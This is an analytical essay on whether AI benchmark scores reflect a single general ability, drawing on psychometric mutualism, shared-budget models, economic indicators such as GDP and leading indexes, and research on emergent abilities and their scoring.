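Here aᵢ is the skill's growth rate, Kᵢ is the limit it would reach without help, and Mᵢⱼ is how much skill j helps it. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

If two skills each have a limit of 10 and M is 0.5 in both directions, both settle at 20. If a second person has a limit of 13 for the first skill and the same limit of 10 for the second, the first skill settles at 24 and the second at 22, so raising one limit raises both skills. If the two limits vary independently and by the same amount from person to person, the final skill levels correlate at 0.8, even though the two skills had no common cause at the start.

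If every skill helps every other equally, mutualism predicts the same correlations as a single general factor. Scores from one point in time therefore cannot distinguish the two theories, but measurements of growth can. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* (Kievit and colleagues, 2017) tested 566 people aged 14 to 25 twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. Mutualism predicts this pattern, and the other theories the article compared do not. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight.

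Van der Maas and colleagues think that g, sampling and mutualism may all play some part in human intelligence. They also distinguish two ways of interpreting a general factor. It could be a common cause, as temperature is for the similar readings on a set of thermometers. Or it could be a summary, like an economic index, which reflects how companies are doing but does not cause their success. The correlations alone do not show which interpretation is right.

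### Skills that share only a budget

Unlike people, language models have developers who choose what to improve. Burnham describes two extreme possibilities. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is improve that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each take their own work to improve, and developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

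AI has at times resembled each of them. AlphaGo could beat the best human players at Go but could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict the next word in fairly unselected text, and they soon overtook specialised programs at many language tasks.

A simple example shows how a general factor could arise in the contingent world. A developer has ten teams, and each trains the model in one skill. Nothing that one team does helps another, but the teams share a budget, and a larger budget buys more of every skill. For each model, then,

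skill = effect of the budget + part specific to that skill

The specific parts reflect how well each team did, and are independent of one another. Because the budget is all that two skills have in common, they correlate at

shared variance ÷ (shared variance + specific variance)

If the shared variance is three times the specific variance, the correlation between any two skills is 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75, similar to the correlations in the real data. The first principal component of the ten skills then accounts for 77.5% of the variance, close to the 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues found on ten benchmarks. So a strong general factor does not require any transfer between skills.

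The example also explains how a combined score can predict better than a single test. A score on one skill reflects both the budget and the luck of the team that worked on it, so using it to predict another skill gives an R² of 0.75 squared, or 0.56. Averaging ten skills cancels most of the luck and leaves mainly the effect of the budget, so the average predicts an eleventh skill with an R² of 0.73. Ho and colleagues' combined score had a similar advantage over single benchmarks, so that advantage is not evidence for a single ability either.

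The correlation depends on how much the budgets differ. In the example, comparing models of similar date and size reduces the shared variance but leaves the specific variance as it was:

| Models compared | Shared variance | Specific variance | Correlation between two skills | First component of ten skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dates and sizes | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 77.5% |
| Similar dates | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 55% |
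| Similar dates and sizes | ⅓ | 1 | 0.25 | 32.5% |
| Identical budgets | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10% |

With identical budgets, each skill accounts for a tenth of the variance and no general factor remains, even though the skills work exactly as they did in the first row.

Epoch AI warns that the range of models compared affects its correlations between benchmarks. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so disagreements between it and other benchmarks are more likely to appear.

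Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the effect of time. For 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. When Krakauer subtracted from each score the value expected from the model's release date, the share fell to 77%. All ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, averaging 0.71. Across-the-board improvement over time therefore explains some of the general factor, but far from all of it. However, this adjustment doesn't remove the effects of size and cost, which can differ greatly among models released in the same month.

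Krakauer also found that, on a set of four benchmarks, the first component accounted for less of the variance among newer models. Its share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for those from the next six months, and 64% for later ones. This might mean that developers had begun to specialise. But the last figure comes from only four models, and some of the benchmarks were close to saturation by then, so the remaining differences in scores on them were mostly noise.

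Size seems to explain another part. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for model size. When a statistical model included size explicitly, that factor became unnecessary, and the model's estimates of the remaining capabilities predicted results on unseen tests better than those of observational scaling laws. Ilić and Gignac's results are less clear-cut, since the number of parameters (the adjustable values a model learns in training) had a correlation of only 0.54 with their general factor. But parameter count is a crude measure of budget, because developers can also spend money on more or better training data.

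### How to tell the two worlds apart

Burnham took the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on agents and coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's best model still led in mathematics and Anthropic's in software engineering. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests the contingent world, because they would need less of it if a single ability improved everything. But they might buy such data even in the deep world if training on one kind of task also helped with others.

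Burnham suggests testing models on something unusual that developers have not trained for. The results should follow the general factor in the deep world but not in the contingent world. However, it is hard to know what counts as unusual, because outsiders cannot see everything a developer has used in training. Benchmarks also attract attention when the best models do badly on them, which creates a selection problem.

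Haznitrama and colleagues came close to such a test. They adapted three psychological tests of human reasoning, working memory and mental flexibility. Across ten models, the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of eleven ordinary benchmarks, as one would expect in the deep world. But the picture version of one test, in which the model must find the missing piece of a pattern, correlated with that average at only 0.09. It correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, another set of visual puzzles, though only six models had taken both. The high overall correlation could also come from a shared budget, because the ten models ranged from cheap to expensive.

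An experiment would be more informative than further analysis of existing scores. A developer could make several copies of one model, give each copy extra training in a different skill, and test all of them on every skill. In the deep world, each copy would improve at everything. In the contingent world, it would improve only at the skill it had practised. If the gains spread to some skills but not others, something like mutualism or overlapping processes would be a better description. Psychologists can't run this experiment on people, because they can't copy a person and vary one part of their education.

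Burnell and colleagues' data provide weak evidence that developers can improve one ability at the expense of another. Some of their 29 models had gone through instruction tuning, which is extra training in following instructions and answering questions. Those models tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50). If the tuning caused both differences, a single underlying ability cannot determine performance on both. But the tuned models differed from the others in other ways too, so the correlations do not establish the cause.

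The answer matters most when developers change what they train for. In the deep world, a rise in the ECI means improvement in nearly everything, including skills that no benchmark covers. In the contingent world, the ECI predicts those skills only if developers are also working on them. Suppose a developer with ten separate skills moves some of its effort to one of them. That skill gains 9 points and each of the others loses 1. The average stays the same, so a forecaster who relies on it would miss all ten changes. The forecaster could not have foreseen this from years of high correlations, because they came from a period when developers were improving all ten skills together.

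The two worlds also differ in what keeps the trend going. If abilities are separate, Burnham argues, developers have to pay for every percentage point on every benchmark. They could probably keep improving every skill as long as they can afford the data and computing power. But if investment slowed, they would have to choose which skills to improve, and the others would no longer improve alongside them.

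## What do economic indicators show about summary numbers?

Economists have been condensing many separate activities into single numbers for about ninety years, and they have seen such numbers fail. An economy looks rather like Burnham's contingent world, because steel mills, hospitals and cinemas do unrelated work but tend to expand and contract together. Economic statistics are therefore a test of how far to trust a summary of things that usually move together.

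### What GDP adds up

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of what a country produces for final use in a year. Grouped by buyer, it is

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

GDP does not count the flour a bakery buys separately, because the price of the bread already includes it. Prices make it possible to add up different kinds of goods. If a car costs $30,000 and a loaf $3, one car counts as much as 10,000 loaves.

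The United States had no reliable measure of total output when the Great Depression began, so politicians could only guess how far it had fallen. In 1932 the Senate asked for estimates of national income, a measure closely related to GDP. Simon Kuznets, an economist at the National Bureau of Economic Research, was in full charge of the work, which the Department of Commerce published as *National Income, 1929-32* (1934). The report had nearly 270 pages and more than 200 tables, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020).

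Kuznets warned readers about the total in the introduction. Policy Research in Macroeconomics' *GDP* reprints the main passages. He listed what he had left out, including unpaid work in the family and illegal trades such as bootlegging. He also thought a single figure was dangerous because "the definiteness of the result suggests, often misleadingly, a precision and simplicity" in the thing measured. People were already concluding that a 30% fall in national income meant a 30% fall in welfare, or that a country with twice the income was twice as well off. Kuznets accepted such statements only with "a host of 'ifs'".

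In *Beyond GDP?*, Jones and Klenow (2010) calculated how far GDP misstates welfare. They asked what share of US consumption would make life as a random American as attractive as life as a random person in another country, such as France, to someone who didn't know how rich they would be or how long they would live. France's GDP per person was 67% of the US level, and its consumption per person was 60%. But the French lived about three years longer, worked 535 hours a year per person compared with 877 in the US, and had less inequality. Each of these differences added roughly 10 percentage points, bringing French welfare to 92% of the US level.

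| Country | GDP per person (US = 100) | Welfare (US = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| France | 67.2 | 91.8 |
| Russia | 37.0 | 20.7 |
| Mexico | 28.6 | 21.9 |
| South Africa | 16.0 | 7.4 |
| Malawi | 1.3 | 0.9 |

Across the 13 countries with detailed surveys, the correlation between GDP per person and welfare was 0.98 on a logarithmic scale, but the median gap between them was about 35%. The correlation was high despite these gaps because income differences were much larger, with the richest country having more than 64 times the income of the poorest. If the gaps were as large as the income differences and unrelated to income, the correlation would be 0.71. Ranking the countries by GDP per person gives the same order as ranking them by welfare, except for Russia and Mexico. Russia had 29% more income than Mexico but slightly lower welfare, mainly because Russians died younger.

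Similarly, a capability index can order models from 2019 to 2026 almost perfectly and still mislead someone choosing between two of this month's best models, whose scores differ by a couple of points.

Income and welfare can also grow at different rates. Across the nine countries that Jones and Klenow followed over time, income growth and welfare growth had a correlation of 0.97. But Indonesia's income per person grew by only 0.4% a year from 1993 to 2006, while welfare grew by 2.7% a year, as life expectancy rose by five years and people consumed a larger share of what the country produced.

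### A hidden state of the economy

GDP is a sum. Some economists have instead tried to infer a common movement behind many series, much as factor analysis looks for a common dimension behind benchmarks. Sargent and Sims proposed a model of this kind in 1977. Stock and Watson (1989), in *New Indexes of Coincident and Leading Economic Indicators*, built a monthly index on it from industrial production, personal income, sales and hours worked. For each series,

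growth = constant + weight × growth of the state of the economy + part specific to the series

Nobody can observe "the state of the economy" directly, so the model defines it as whatever accounts for the common movement of the four series. Stock and Watson gave a reason to prefer an index of this common movement to GDP for dating recessions. A drought could reduce GDP by cutting farm output while factories, shops and employment carried on as before. Most people would not call that a recession, and the index would barely change.

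The resulting index tracked the economy well. Its six-month growth had a correlation of about 0.88 with that of gross national product (GNP), the measure of total output that US statisticians then favoured. But Stock and Watson warned against concluding that a single cause drove the index. If a model uses only three series and ignores patterns over time, it has three weights to choose and three correlations to explain, so it cannot fail a test. With more series it can fail, but passing still doesn't establish a single cause. Oil prices might start one downturn and interest rates the next. If both reduce production, income, sales and hours in the same proportions, one index will describe both downturns.

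That is a more general version of the shared budget in the previous section. A single number works as long as the various causes move the components in roughly the same proportions. Its past success is little evidence that it will work when a new cause moves them in different proportions.

### The recession of 1990

Stock and Watson also wanted to predict recessions. From 55 candidate series, they chose seven that had tended to move before the rest of the economy, such as building permits and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. They used these to calculate a leading index, which forecast growth over the next six months, and the probability of a recession six months ahead. They fitted the model to data from 1959 to September 1988 and began publishing the results in May 1989, so the published forecasts were tested on data that had not been used to fit the model.

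*A Procedure for Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators* (Stock and Watson, 1993) reports that the model's forecasts were more accurate than expected for a year and a half. The typical error up to April 1990 was 1.35 percentage points, compared with 2.89 in the data used to build the model. The economy peaked in July 1990, but in June the model had put the probability of a recession six months ahead at 5%. In August it forecast growth at an annual rate of 3.6% over the next six months, but Stock and Watson's index of current activity fell at a rate of 7.3%.

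That index still described the present accurately, and only the leading series had failed. The index's relation to GNP was, if anything, closer than before. By November the model gave an 80% probability that the economy was in a recession, which was correct but too late to count as a forecast.

Interest rates were a large part of the trouble. Just before the recessions that began in 1973, 1980 and 1981, the yield on ten-year government bonds was 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points below the yield on one-year bonds. In July 1990 it was 0.4 points above. Stock and Watson thought this was because the earlier recessions had followed tight monetary policy, which shows up in interest rates, whereas the 1990 recession came with a collapse in confidence and the threat of war in the Persian Gulf.

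Stock and Watson examined 45 indicators and found that almost all of them had done badly in the 1990 recession. Even a broad index, an equally weighted combination of 41 indicators, did about as badly as assuming constant growth. They found seven series that would have put the probability of recession at 84% to 92% from July to October 1990, but the same seven would have given hardly any warning in 1969 or 1974. The indicators that would have signalled the 1990 recession were easy to identify only after it had happened.

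Stock and Watson (2003), in *How Did Leading Indicator Forecasts Perform during the 2001 Recession?*, found that professional forecasters had struggled with that recession, as they had with the previous one, and that its cause again differed from those of recent recessions.

This suggests that a jump in AI capability would be hard to foresee from a summary of past capability. Stock and Watson had thirty years of monthly data, which included five recessions, and their index was still fitted to the causes of those particular recessions. The frontier trend in AI has had only one clear change of slope, around the arrival of reasoning models. A forecaster could find series that moved shortly before it, but would have no second case on which to test them. Most forecasts from the ECI don't use leading series and instead extend a line, which has no turning points.

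### How people break a statistical relation

In 1990 a relation between an indicator and the economy failed because the next recession had a different cause from earlier ones. Such relations can also fail because people respond to the indicator or to the policy based on it.

In 1975, Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, wrote about attempts to steer the economy through the money supply. A statistical relationship that had looked reliable tended to collapse once officials used it for control, because banks and their customers found ways around the controls. The general version, Goodhart's law, is usually quoted in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

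With AI, the pressure could push scores up or down. Customers and investors reward high scores, so a developer has a reason to train for the benchmarks in an index, and the score would then overstate the model's wider ability. But if a government required extra safety tests for every model with an ECI above 170, a developer could hold its score at 169 by neglecting a few skills that the benchmarks cover while improving others that they don't. The score would then understate the model's wider ability. In both cases, the past relationship between the score and everything else would be a poor guide.

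The Lucas critique applies even when nobody targets the measure. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that relations estimated under one policy reflect how people behaved under that policy. His best-known example is that, in past data, unemployment was low when inflation was high. A government might therefore try to lower unemployment by keeping inflation permanently higher. But the old pattern arose partly because inflation surprised people. Once workers and firms expect higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and unemployment drifts back up.

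A training method is the AI equivalent of a policy. If developers began to train almost entirely on week-long software projects, for example, a given rise in the ECI could come with a very different change in the time horizon than before, even without any manipulation.

### Growth depends on the weights

Even with perfect data that no one is gaming, the same data can produce several different totals. Kuznets (1946) wrote in *Problems of Interpretation* that before drawing conclusions from national income, one should examine, among other things, how unlike products are valued and added. A country that produces only bread and computers illustrates the problem.

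| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loaves | 100 at $1 | 100 at $1 |
| Computers | 10 at $10 | 40 at $2 |
| Total at current prices | $200 | $180 |

The country makes as much bread as before and four times as many computers, yet the value of its output has fallen by 10%. Statisticians measure real growth by holding prices fixed. Output rises by 150% at year 1 prices, from $200 to $500, but by 50% at year 2 prices, from $120 to $180.

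Neither answer is a mistake. A computer was worth ten loaves in the first year and two in the second, so the extra thirty computers count for much more at the old prices. This is the index-number problem. One compromise, the Fisher index, takes the geometric mean of the two ratios:

√(2.5 × 1.5) = 1.94

That makes growth 94%, a figure that corresponds to no actual set of prices.

Over longer periods the goods change, so statisticians calculate growth between each pair of neighbouring years and multiply the results. The United States has measured real GDP this way since 1996, using a chained Fisher index. Each comparison needs only goods that exist in both years, so the index can span the change from typewriters to smartphones even though hardly anyone chose between them. The ECI links old and new benchmarks in the same way, through models tested on both.

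Chains can drift, however. Suppose that coffee and tea both cost $2 and shoppers buy ten packets of each. Coffee then goes on sale at $1, and they buy thirty packets of coffee and five of tea. A week later the old price returns. If each link uses the purchases of the week before, the basket first falls from $40 to $30 and then a different basket rises from $40 to $70:

0.75 × 1.75 = 1.31

The index is up 31%, although every price is back where it started. A Fisher index avoids the error here if purchases also return to normal, though it can drift in more complicated cases.

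The ECI avoids this kind of drift because it fits all the scores jointly, so different routes through the data can't give one model two scores. But its old scores change with each new fit, whereas a GDP link between 1996 and 1997 stays the same when statisticians add another year, apart from corrections to the data. Neither procedure solves the underlying problem that the things being compared at the two ends of the series are different.

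### GDP as a gauge of AI progress

Some AI researchers have proposed tracking the economy instead of capability scores. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used world output to define a slow takeoff, meaning a gradual transition to transformative AI. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades. A slow takeoff would therefore include several years of extraordinary growth before any faster growth.

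The definition is useful because it specifies in advance what would prove a prediction wrong, and it doesn't require agreement on what intelligence is. It also counts AI only when somebody puts it to use. Someone can accept the definition without sharing Christiano's broader reasons for expecting continuity, and can still predict a fast takeoff.

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that economic output is the wrong thing to watch. People trying to reduce the risks from AI need to act before the point of no return, after which they can no longer do much about them, and that point could come before growth speeds up. For instance, a developer might keep its best system in-house to speed up its own research, which would hardly change world output. Kokotajlo also argued that people care about takeoff speed because of other things that don't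 have to follow GDP, such as whether small accidents will serve as warnings or whether many groups will have similar AI systems.

In *Making AI Count*, Coyle and Poquiz (2025) expect national accounts to show a transformation only after long lags. Much AI use is free. By their figures, ChatGPT had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and 400 million weekly users in May 2025, so fewer than one in twenty users paid for that service. Companies also use AI as an input, and statistical agencies tend to record spending on it together with other software. Even a perfect record of inputs and outputs could miss changes in how people work. Coyle and Poquiz point out that such records from the arrival of steam power would have shown more steam engines in use and more cotton produced, but not the factory system.

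Timing also distorts productivity figures. Brookings' *Counting AI* describes how companies spend on reorganising work around AI before they get much back. The accounts treat most of that spending as a running cost, although it is an investment, so measured productivity can dip first and rise later. GDP also omits some of the harm from AI, such as greater exposure to cyberattacks.

Missing a percentage point of growth would make it hard to spot AI's early effects, but it would not hide growth of 19% a year. Most of the complaints about free chatbots and slow statistics therefore don't undermine Christiano's definition. The index-number problem is more serious. In the example with bread and computers, output more than doubled at the old prices but grew by only half at the new ones. If AI made some services nearly free within a year, whether output had "doubled" could depend on the formula.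 Better statistics wouldn't resolve this problem or Kokotajlo's objection, which concerns the order of events. He seems right that GDP is a poor early warning, though it can confirm afterward that AI has transformed the economy.

### Capability has no prices

Brookings suggests using benchmark scores to adjust the accounts for improvements in quality. If a subscription still costs $20 after the model becomes twice as good, the quality-adjusted price has halved and real output should double. But somebody would have to decide what "twice as good" means. A rise in the ECI from 140 to 150 does not show whether a subscriber now gets 10% more service or ten times as much.

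Here the analogy between GDP and a capability index breaks down. GDP can add cars to loaves because people trade them at known rates, and those rates reflect, however roughly, what buyers want. There is no market in which mathematics trades for writing at a known rate. Take two invented models:

| | Mathematics | Writing | Equal weights | Writing counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 160 | 150 | 155 | 153.3 |
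| Model B | 150 | 156 | 153 | 154 |

Which model counts as more capable depends on the weight given to each skill. In the ECI, those weights come from the statistical fit and the mix of published benchmarks, neither of which reflects how useful or dangerous a skill is.

Jones and Klenow faced the same difficulty when they measured welfare instead of GDP. Unlike consumption, extra years of life have no price, so they had to choose a value for them. They assumed that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American was worth $6 million. Changing that to $5 million or $7 million moved the median gap between welfare and income from 35% to 30% or 40%. The choice of which country's living standards to use when valuing lost years of life mattered far more. Life expectancy in Malawi was 27 years below that of the United States. Welfare in the United States was 106 times as high as in Malawi when they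 valued those years by Malawi's living standards, and 796 times as high when they used American living standards.

A capability index could weight each skill by what customers spend on it, much as economic indicators weight goods by price. That would suit an investor, but it would repeat the omissions that Kuznets listed in 1934, because skills that nobody pays for openly would get no weight. The index would leave out help with cyberattacks, just as national income estimates left out bootlegging.

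## Can single abilities appear suddenly while the total rises smoothly?

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether AI progress is smooth overall but made up of abilities that each appear suddenly, much as a country's output can grow steadily while individual factories open and close overnight. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

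In this debate, an *emergent* ability is one that smaller models lack and larger models have. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, and then the score rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. LaMDA, a family of Google models, showed the same pattern but needed about 10²³ operations. On MMLU, models trained with 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

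Small models' scores on the Word in Context test did not predict that a larger model would beat chance. The test measures whether a model can tell when a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance without a major change to either, using about eight times as much compute.

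But the scale at which an ability appears varies between models. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Better training data may explain this. A threshold of 10²³ operations therefore depends as much on the training methods of the time as on the ability itself.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring partly explained the sudden jumps. A test that gives credit only for a perfect answer can hide gradual improvement. On six of their tasks, the probability that small models assigned to the right answer rose with model size, even though their scores stayed flat.

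Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, developed this into a general explanation. Suppose an answer consists of L tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, and the model gets each one right with probability p. If the errors are independent, then

probability of a perfect answer = pᴸ

The same formula applies to any task in which every step has to succeed:

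| Reliability per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

A seemingly modest improvement in reliability, from 90% to 99% per step, takes a model from almost certain to fail a 50-step task to more likely than not to complete it. To succeed half the time, a model needs 93.3% reliability per step on a 10-step task and 99.3% on a 100-step task. Longer tasks therefore become feasible later, even if every step uses the same skill.

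Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having GPT-3 models of four sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When only perfect answers counted, performance on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When they counted the wrong digits in the same answers instead, performance improved smoothly. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions, so they also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models were above chance.

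The gaps between model sizes also contributed. One GPT-3 model had 6.7 billion parameters and the next had 175 billion. Without measurements in between, even a fairly gradual rise will look like a step.

Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many researchers, and found that over 92% of its claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods. One requires the answer to match the correct text exactly, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. The 92% would be less striking if most BIG-Bench tasks used those methods anyway. The rescoring of LaMDA's multiple-choice answers is stronger evidence, because its jumps disappeared when they scored the same outputs using the probabilities the model gave to each option.

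Finally, they created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to emerge suddenly.

These experiments show that scoring can produce jumps and did produce some well-known ones. Schaeffer and colleagues state that they do not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

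A jump that comes from the scoring can still matter in practice. A customer who needs a program that runs gets little from one that is 90% correct. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, point out that in many practical and policy settings, people care about the all-or-nothing result. In such cases, the mirage argument bears more on whether the jump can be predicted than on whether it happens. Someone who has measured a model's reliability per step can estimate when the whole task will become feasible. The estimate is rough because real errors are not independent, and a model that can detect its own mistakes can do better than the formula implies.

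### Thresholds that survive smoother scoring

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found some jumps that remained under smoother measures, so scoring does not explain all of them. The researchers trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters and compared them by *pre-training loss*, the average error in predicting the next token. Models with the same loss performed about equally well on 12 sets of test questions, whatever their size.

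On eight of the sets, scores improved smoothly from the beginning. The other four were two exams, MMLU and a similar one in Chinese, and two sets of school mathematics problems, one in each language. Scores on these four stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues rescored the two exams using the probability the models gave to the correct option, and the threshold remained.

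Du and colleagues also used the Brier score, the measure that had smoothed out LaMDA's jumps. It adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a model assigns and the truth, so lower is better. This score improved before the threshold because the models became less overconfident, not because they got better at picking the right answer. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in a random option scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, an average of 1.5. A model that gives each option 25% always scores 0.75, half as much, though it is no better at identifying the answer. In the experiment, the models did not beat 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement could also have come from reduced overconfidence.

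Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve, with scores staying flat until the loss fell below 2.2 and then climbing gradually. This is still a problem for forecasters, because the flat part doesn't show where the bend will come. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a very different task, continuing a numerical sequence that had appeared earlier in the input. Models of different sizes acquired each part of this ability at about the same loss.

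The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists further tasks on which scores jumped even with partial credit, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. The translation example is weaker than it looks because it relies on BLEU, a score based on how many short runs of words match a reference translation. Simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues show that BLEU can change sharply when the error rate per token changes only slightly.

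### Knowing the answer and knowing the format

MMLU is the most studied of the surviving cases, and much of its jump seems to have little to do with knowledge. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examined 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Changing to the Brier score did not remove the jump, but training the models on multiple-choice questions did.

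The practice questions came from other exams, so the models were not memorising MMLU's answers. Before practice, models began to beat chance at about 1.3 × 10²² operations of training compute. After 64,000 practice examples, they did so at 5.6 × 10²⁰, about 23 times less. A straight-line fit of accuracy against the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation in accuracy before practice and 95% after.

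Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also removed the need to choose a letter by giving models each MMLU question without a list of options and taking the answer whose text the model assigned the highest probability. Scores then rose more smoothly with compute. They made the opposite change to two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, by rewriting them in MMLU's format. Models from before November 2023 then scored well below newer ones with the same compute, although the two groups had been level on the original versions. The newer models' advantage was mostly in answering multiple-choice questions, and they didn't necessarily know more.

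This suggests that people can find out in advance whether an ability is close. Snell and colleagues turned the idea into a forecasting method. They represented the bend as

score = chance score + constant × max(threshold − loss, 0)

They then gave weak models extra training on a task, called fine-tuning, which moved the threshold towards weaker models, and training on more examples moved it further. They repeated this with different amounts of data to estimate the threshold for a model given only a few examples in its instructions and no extra training. They made the forecasts from versions of a 3-billion-parameter model that scored at or near chance, and checked them against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

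On MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, the method worked with about a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared. On two other tests, it needed about half. If better software cuts the compute needed sixfold each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a fourfold gap gives only about nine months' warning, and less if developers are also increasing their compute. For abilities that models have already begun to show, OpenAI had made predictions across a thousandfold difference in compute.

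### Luck in a single training run

Two models of the same size, trained on the same data, can differ in whether they have an ability at all. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They repeated the training hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which determines details such as the network's starting values. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups, with some models succeeding and others failing almost completely.

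As the models grew, the proportion that succeeded rose gradually. Suppose it rises from 20% to 40%, 60% and 80% over four sizes. Most models then fail at the first two sizes and succeed at the last two, so the ability appears to jump, although the proportion rose by the same amount each time. Anyone who trains a single model at each size sees only one success or failure per size.

The scoring does not explain this division, because the division remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the models' errors on a continuous scale. It also appeared in a real language model. They took a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, reset its final layers 80 times with different random values, and continued training on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, almost every copy failed to give a valid multiple-choice answer. At 10%, only some copies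 had learned to do so. Above 20%, they all had. A model three times the size succeeded consistently with the 10% mixture.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models for the cause of sudden jumps. They studied Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training, using ten random seeds for each of five sizes. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. During training, the probability a model gave to the correct next number stayed very low and then rose suddenly. The timing of this rise varied between seeds, but on average it came earlier in larger models.

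The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model uses when predicting the next one. Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns from 16 of the model's attention components into the last version saved before the jump. That version could then largely do the task, so it had previously been unable to because it lacked those patterns.

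A sudden jump in performance can also follow gradual learning inside the model. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found that models slowly learned useful internal features while their performance was still poor, then mastered the task abruptly. Researchers who knew which features to look for might therefore get some warning of a jump.

The mirage argument doesn't explain these results, which show real changes inside models. However, the models are tiny by current standards (the largest Pythia model in the attention study had 410 million parameters), and the tasks are very simple. An ability such as running a long research project presumably depends on many of these small skills, so it may develop more gradually than any one of them.

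### What adding does

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offered a way to reconcile sudden skills with smooth progress. They proposed that models learn separate skills or pieces of knowledge, each of which they either have or lack, and that they learn the most frequently useful ones first. If usefulness falls off in a regular way, the average error falls smoothly:

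remaining avoidable error ∝ (number of skills learned)⁻ᵅ

They built an artificial example with 500 subtasks and α = 0.4. At that value, the formula implies that doubling the number of skills removes about 24% of the remaining avoidable error. On each subtask, the network made almost no progress for a while and then improved rapidly. These improvements came at different times for different subtasks, so the overall error fell smoothly.

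Michaud and colleagues found that Pythia language models suddenly became able to predict some tokens at one particular size, but predictions for most tokens improved at several sizes. They suggest that most predictions depend on many skills at once. If so, some abilities improve smoothly because they combine smaller abilities that each appear suddenly.

The same reasoning applies to an aggregate measure of capability. Give each task an S-curve, as in the formula for the ECI, and take a weighted average:

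total = Σ weightᵢ × σ(slopeᵢ × (capability − difficultyᵢ))

The weights sum to 1, so with 1,000 equally weighted tasks, one ability that goes from complete failure to complete success raises the total by 0.1 percentage points, however steep its curve is.

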